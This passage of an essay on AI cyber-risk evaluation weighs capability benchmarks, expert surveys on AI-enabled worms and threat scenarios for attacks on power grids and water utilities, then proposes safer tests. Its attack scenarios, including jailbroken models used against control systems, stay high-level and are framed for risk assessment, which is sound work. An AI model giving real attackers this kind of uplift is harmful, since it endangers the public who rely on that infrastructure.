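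Two of the scenarios are about infrastructure. In the smaller one, attackers open circuit breakers at a regional American electricity company, cutting power to tens of thousands of customers for hours or days. In the larger one, they send commands to about thirty substations at once, cutting power to around a million customers. In its explanations for the larger scenario, Claude said that 2025 models couldn't help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to solve both benchmarks probably could.

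That ability already exists. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench. But neither benchmark tests whether a model can control a physical process, so the link between solving these challenges and opening a circuit breaker is Claude's guess.

The attackers in both infrastructure scenarios are state institutions that can put about a hundred people and $10 million into a year-long operation. Murray and colleagues left out hobbyist attacks on infrastructure because they judged them unrealistic. Most cyber thresholds concern help for novices, but in this analysis the danger to the grid comes from attackers who are already highly skilled.

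It would be hard to include novices in the estimate. If no amateur has ever blacked out a region, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any amount of uplift still gives zero. An analyst would have to make up the number of future attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem, call their results illustrative, and advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

### A worm that needs only one exploit

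A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from computer to computer, so attackers who release one can reach many victims without breaking into each one. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the damage from worms that wipe or encrypt data, as NotPetya did. Halstead and Righetti chose worms partly because one narrow skill seems to hold most attackers back. Attackers need what they call an "elite exploit", which works on more than ten million computers, gives full control and doesn't require the victim to click on anything. They contrast worms with attacks on critical infrastructure, which require a much wider range of skills.

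The best evidence that the exploit is the bottleneck is how quickly attackers did the rest of the work once exploits had leaked. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. By the end of June, other attackers had used them in both NotPetya and WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals.

Halstead and Righetti surveyed between 17 and 21 cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. They asked about a hypothetical trial in which an AI model with public weights and no safeguards enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months.

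| Median estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | With the hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti consider the totals of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible, because worms have averaged only about $1 billion of damage a year since 2009. They give more weight to a calculation based on attackers' capability, their willingness and the damage per worm, which suggests that the hypothetical model would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion of damage a year. Even that estimate is uncertain, since the top of each group's 90% range is ten to a hundred times the bottom. The groups roughly agreed on the size of the risk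 but disagreed about which attackers it would come from. Past damage is also uncertain, with NotPetya's cost estimated at $9.1 billion by one method and $2.6 billion by another.

OpenAI defines severe harm at a level that even the largest possible worm might not reach. WannaCry doubled its infections about every 1.2 hours until a researcher found a switch that stopped it. Halstead and Righetti reject the extrapolation that 13 more hours at that rate would have caused $3.9 trillion in damage, because defenders would have disconnected their machines and the worm would have started to run out of new ones. A company that has already closed because a tenth of its computers are infected also loses little more when the rest are infected. They use $150 billion as a rough upper bound for a worm today, based mainly on scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's. That is 150 times the figure in California's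 SB 53 but below $200 billion, the lowest reading of OpenAI's threshold.

A worm could wipe the computers in all forty billing offices in one night. It would stop the pumps only if it also got into the control systems, or if the utilities shut down their plants as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline did. Halstead and Righetti exclude attacks that cause physical damage, so their figures don't cover a long water outage.

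The survey ended in January 2026, before the release of Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to make elite exploits this accessible in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late. They haven't ruled out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos would already be enough, and nobody has published the trial that would settle the question.

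### Making a threshold testable

METR's example tier shows how a developer could replace words like "significant" with a measurement. An evaluator would time human experts on offensive security challenges and check whether the model solves the ones that take experts eight hours at least half the time. Before developing a model that meets this bar, the developer would need security good enough to stop most thieves from stealing the model's weights. Before releasing it, the developer would have to check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced cyber abilities.

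The tier is easy to apply, and current models have almost certainly passed it. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, which takes a human 20 hours, in six of ten attempts. But the tier measures only the first of the five premises, and 50% reliability can mean very different things in a long attack.

Suppose an attack consists of ten eight-hour tasks, and each has to succeed before the next can begin. A model that solves each task half the time would complete all ten about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). If it could try each task up to three times, with independent chances of success, it would complete the attack about 26% of the time (0.875¹⁰). It can probably keep trying on an unmonitored network, but the first failure on a monitored one may alert someone. The same test score could therefore correspond to negligible or serious danger, depending on how well the target detects intruders.

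The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers start their threat scenarios from the harm. They would choose the worst plausible outcomes, using past attacks, surveys and workshops, and write a scenario for each. They would state their assumptions about the attackers' tools and skills, look for the steps that hold attackers back, and consider matching the scenario to particular tests.

For the water example, a scenario might involve ten experienced criminals with six months and a jailbroken model. They use a flaw in the shared remote-access program to enter forty utilities, take over the pumps at thirty of them within an hour, and keep those pumps out of service for two weeks. Each part of this scenario suggests something to measure, much of which a browser exploit does not demonstrate.

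Some companies have written thresholds of this kind. The most specific one in Jackson and colleagues' survey comes from Magic, which develops AI for programming. It describes a talented computer science student who, with three months and $1 million for computing, has "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure". The threshold specifies the attacker, time and budget, so an evaluator could recruit such students and give them a mock plant to attack. "Substantial" and "breaking" would still need definitions.

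Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected company network for much less than criminals charge for the service. However, the ability it lists for this outcome is solving complex capture-the-flag tasks as well as a professional. A company's threshold can therefore describe a realistic attack even if its tests rely on puzzles.

SWE-bench Verified, the Forum's own example of a benchmark that could be matched to a threat, has a similar weakness. It measures how well a model fixes ordinary software bugs. The Forum lists how to translate test performance into risk as an open question.

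### Could the tests understate the danger?

A test of one break-in can make a model look less dangerous than it is, because attackers will attempt many. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, far more than the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI. If the true total is $200 billion, a model that doubled cybercrime would add enough damage in a year to reach OpenAI's lowest figure without causing a single large attack. The number of attacks grew most in the scenarios for phishing and for data theft using bought passwords, neither of which requires an advanced exploit. A model could therefore do a great deal of financial damage even if it scores poorly on the tests that developers publish.

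Financial losses add up across victims and months much more readily than outages do. If two hundred towns each lose their water for a day, on different days, the total loss may be large, but no region has gone without water for two weeks. Small intrusions become infrastructure-scale harm only if they happen together or hit something that many people depend on. That could happen among small utilities, since a region may depend on dozens of them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that current models' abilities have particular implications for small, under-resourced operators in critical sectors.

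Skill tests can also serve as an early warning. In 2017, the second worm appeared two months after the exploits were published. A developer that sees a model write such exploits in a test may have very little time to protect the model, and would be unwise to wait for proof of real damage. This is a strong argument for safeguards against worms, but a weaker one for safeguards against attacks on pumps and power stations, where exploits are one of several obstacles. A test that covers only exploits doesn't show whether attackers are about to overcome the others.

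### Could they overstate it?

A few months without a catastrophe is weak evidence about how dangerous a model is. According to Epoch AI, some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5's release caused no catastrophe, even though the model seemed to match Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks. But even if the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm were 41%, as the experts estimated for a model without safeguards, there would be about a 77% chance of six months without one (0.59^0.5). GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, so its record is weak evidence of what would happen if attackers had a similar model without them.

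A better argument is that defenders get the same tools, so they can find flaws before attackers do and write patches faster. But a patch helps only once people install it, and AI does less to speed that up. Halstead and Righetti guess that for widely used software, 90% of installations happen between two weeks and three months after release. They expect new AI models to increase the risk from worms in this period. After six to twelve months, defenders may start to gain the advantage as AI-checked software replaces older versions.

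This works for phones and office computers, but much less well for the control equipment at water utilities, which operators rarely replace or patch. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that the costs may favour attackers. It adds that the medium-term risk depends on who has the best tools, the computing power to run them and an economic incentive.

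Criminals face practical limits that skill tests don't measure. In Murray and colleagues' discussion of ransomware, some experts said that the hardest part of joining the business isn't technical. The LockBit gang asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are less likely to take a threat from an unknown group seriously. Other experts doubted that gangs would want to attack much more often, because this would attract the police. These limits apply to people who want to be paid, but someone who only wants to destroy things doesn't need a reputation or a way to collect ransom.

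Motive limits the most capable attackers in a different way. In SaferAI's larger grid scenario, the state attackers want to do billions of dollars of damage but hold back from doing more to avoid provoking all-out retaliation.

A model that gives the same ability to many more people weakens that restraint. Halstead and Righetti estimate that there are 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled individual hackers. If a quarter of them could develop an elite exploit, that would be 2,500 to 25,000 people. If one in a thousand of those were willing to release a destructive worm, there would be between two and 25 such people. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but it illustrates how a few people could be willing even if most are not. Some would also do more damage than they intended, as happened when NotPetya, which was aimed at Ukraine, spread to other countries.

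Restraint, logistics and repair protect better against a long regional outage than against financial loss. Break-in tests probably understate the financial losses a widely available model could cause, while a high score probably makes the model seem closer than it is to being able to leave a region without water.

### Tests that would fill the gaps

Developers and governments could measure several of the missing steps without endangering anyone.

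| Missing step | Test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past live defenders | A range with a security team working in shifts | A team that expects an attack may be unusually alert |
| Uplift to attackers | A trial with and without the model, at several levels of skill | Nobody can recruit a hostile state's hackers |
| Reaching many victims | Forty different simulated networks that share one program, with a single budget | The copies may be more alike than real utilities |
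| Controlling equipment | Real pumps and controllers in a sealed laboratory | Only a few types of equipment |
| Outlasting repair | The same laboratory, with operators who can switch to manual control and replace parts | One plant, without the shortages of a regional emergency |

The test with forty networks should record how many the model controls at once, because a utility that recovers before the next one fails can help its neighbour. The repair test should record hours without water rather than whether the model reached the controls. These results would replace most of the invented percentages in the water example with measured ones, at least for one kind of plant.

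Spending all the effort on better break-in tests would be a mistake. Murray and colleagues found that their four factors each contributed a similar amount to the uncertainty in the total. If that is right, knowing the exact chance of a successful break-in would leave most of that uncertainty in place. The researchers also suggest estimating rare, extreme losses separately, because experts find it hard to account for them when giving an average.

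Evaluators can't safely answer some questions by experiment. They can't cut off a region's water to see how long repairs take, and they can't let a model attack a working plant, where even a scan can knock equipment offline. They also can't release a "harmless" worm to see how far it spreads. The Melissa worm of 1999 did no direct damage to the data on infected computers, but it caused so much traffic that networks shut down. Trials also can't measure people's willingness to attack, because the volunteers have already agreed to do it. Researchers can instead count real attacks and study the people behind them.

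Table-top exercises can cover part of what is left. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026), Shamir, van Soest and colleagues describe three that they ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI-enabled crisis. An exercise about the forty utilities could show that two regions were counting on the same spare pumps, or that nobody had the authority to ration water, but it couldn't show whether a model can break the pumps.
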